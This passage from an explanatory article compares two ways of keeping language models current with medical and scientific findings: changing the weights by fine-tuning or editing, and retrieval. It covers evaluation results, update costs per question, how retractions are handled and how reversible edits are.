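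It is less clear how much of the gain comes from replacing old knowledge. Going back to an earlier staging rule would change the answer in only about 50 of the 1,992 cases. On those, the updated model got 31 right and the original 28. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better staging in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote both the training items and the test cases, which could favour models trained on its style.

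Such tests need current answers, because a model that had successfully updated its knowledge would lose marks against outdated ones. On an older benchmark, extended matching raised the model's score on liver cancer questions from 63.1 to 82.1 per cent, but lowered its score on lung cancer questions from 32.7 to 23.2 per cent. Experts found that 92.2 per cent of the liver questions still agreed with current guidelines, compared with 43.8 per cent of the lung questions.

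### Choosing between weights and retrieval

Changing the weights makes the most sense when many people ask about the same stable material. Suppose an update costs $5,000. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, ten retrieved passages cost about 2.6 cents per question, so the update would pay for itself after replacing retrieval for about 190,000 questions. If each question instead required 900,000 tokens of papers, which cost $7.20, the update would pay for itself after about 700 questions. Both estimates assume that the updated model answers as well as one given the papers, which FineTuneBench gives little reason to expect.

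Trained knowledge also helps before any search begins. A model that has learned the name of a new technique can search for it and detect when a paper misuses it.

| | Changing the weights | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | High at the start, then nothing extra per question | Low at the start, then a charge for every question |
| Delay | Until training and testing finish | Until the paper enters the index |
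| Sources | No path from an answer to a paper | The reader can open the cited passage |
| Retracted finding | Retrain, or remove a recorded change | Delete or label the paper |

Retrieval is the better choice for individual findings because readers can check the source and a retraction takes only one change to the index. Later papers that relied on the retracted result will still be in the index, however. A finding learned during pretraining has no separate place in the weights from which anyone could delete it.

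Smaller updates are easier to reverse. ROME adds a single matrix to W, so anyone who has kept that matrix can subtract it. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that the form of the change can also reveal the edited layer. LoRA's added weights can be switched off together, but removing one paper's influence means retraining them without that paper. Retraining is practical with 2,530 items and a small model.

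A model may not fully apply the evidence it retrieves, as Zeng and colleagues showed with revised guidelines. Retrieval and training work best together here, because developers can train a model to use evidence well and keep the findings in an index, as OpenScholar-8B's developers did.

Training on contrasts might serve the same purpose. A model trained to distinguish old recommendations from new ones may be better at spotting the changed condition in a guideline it has just retrieved. Huang and colleagues compared fine-tuning with retrieval as alternatives, so they did not test the two together.
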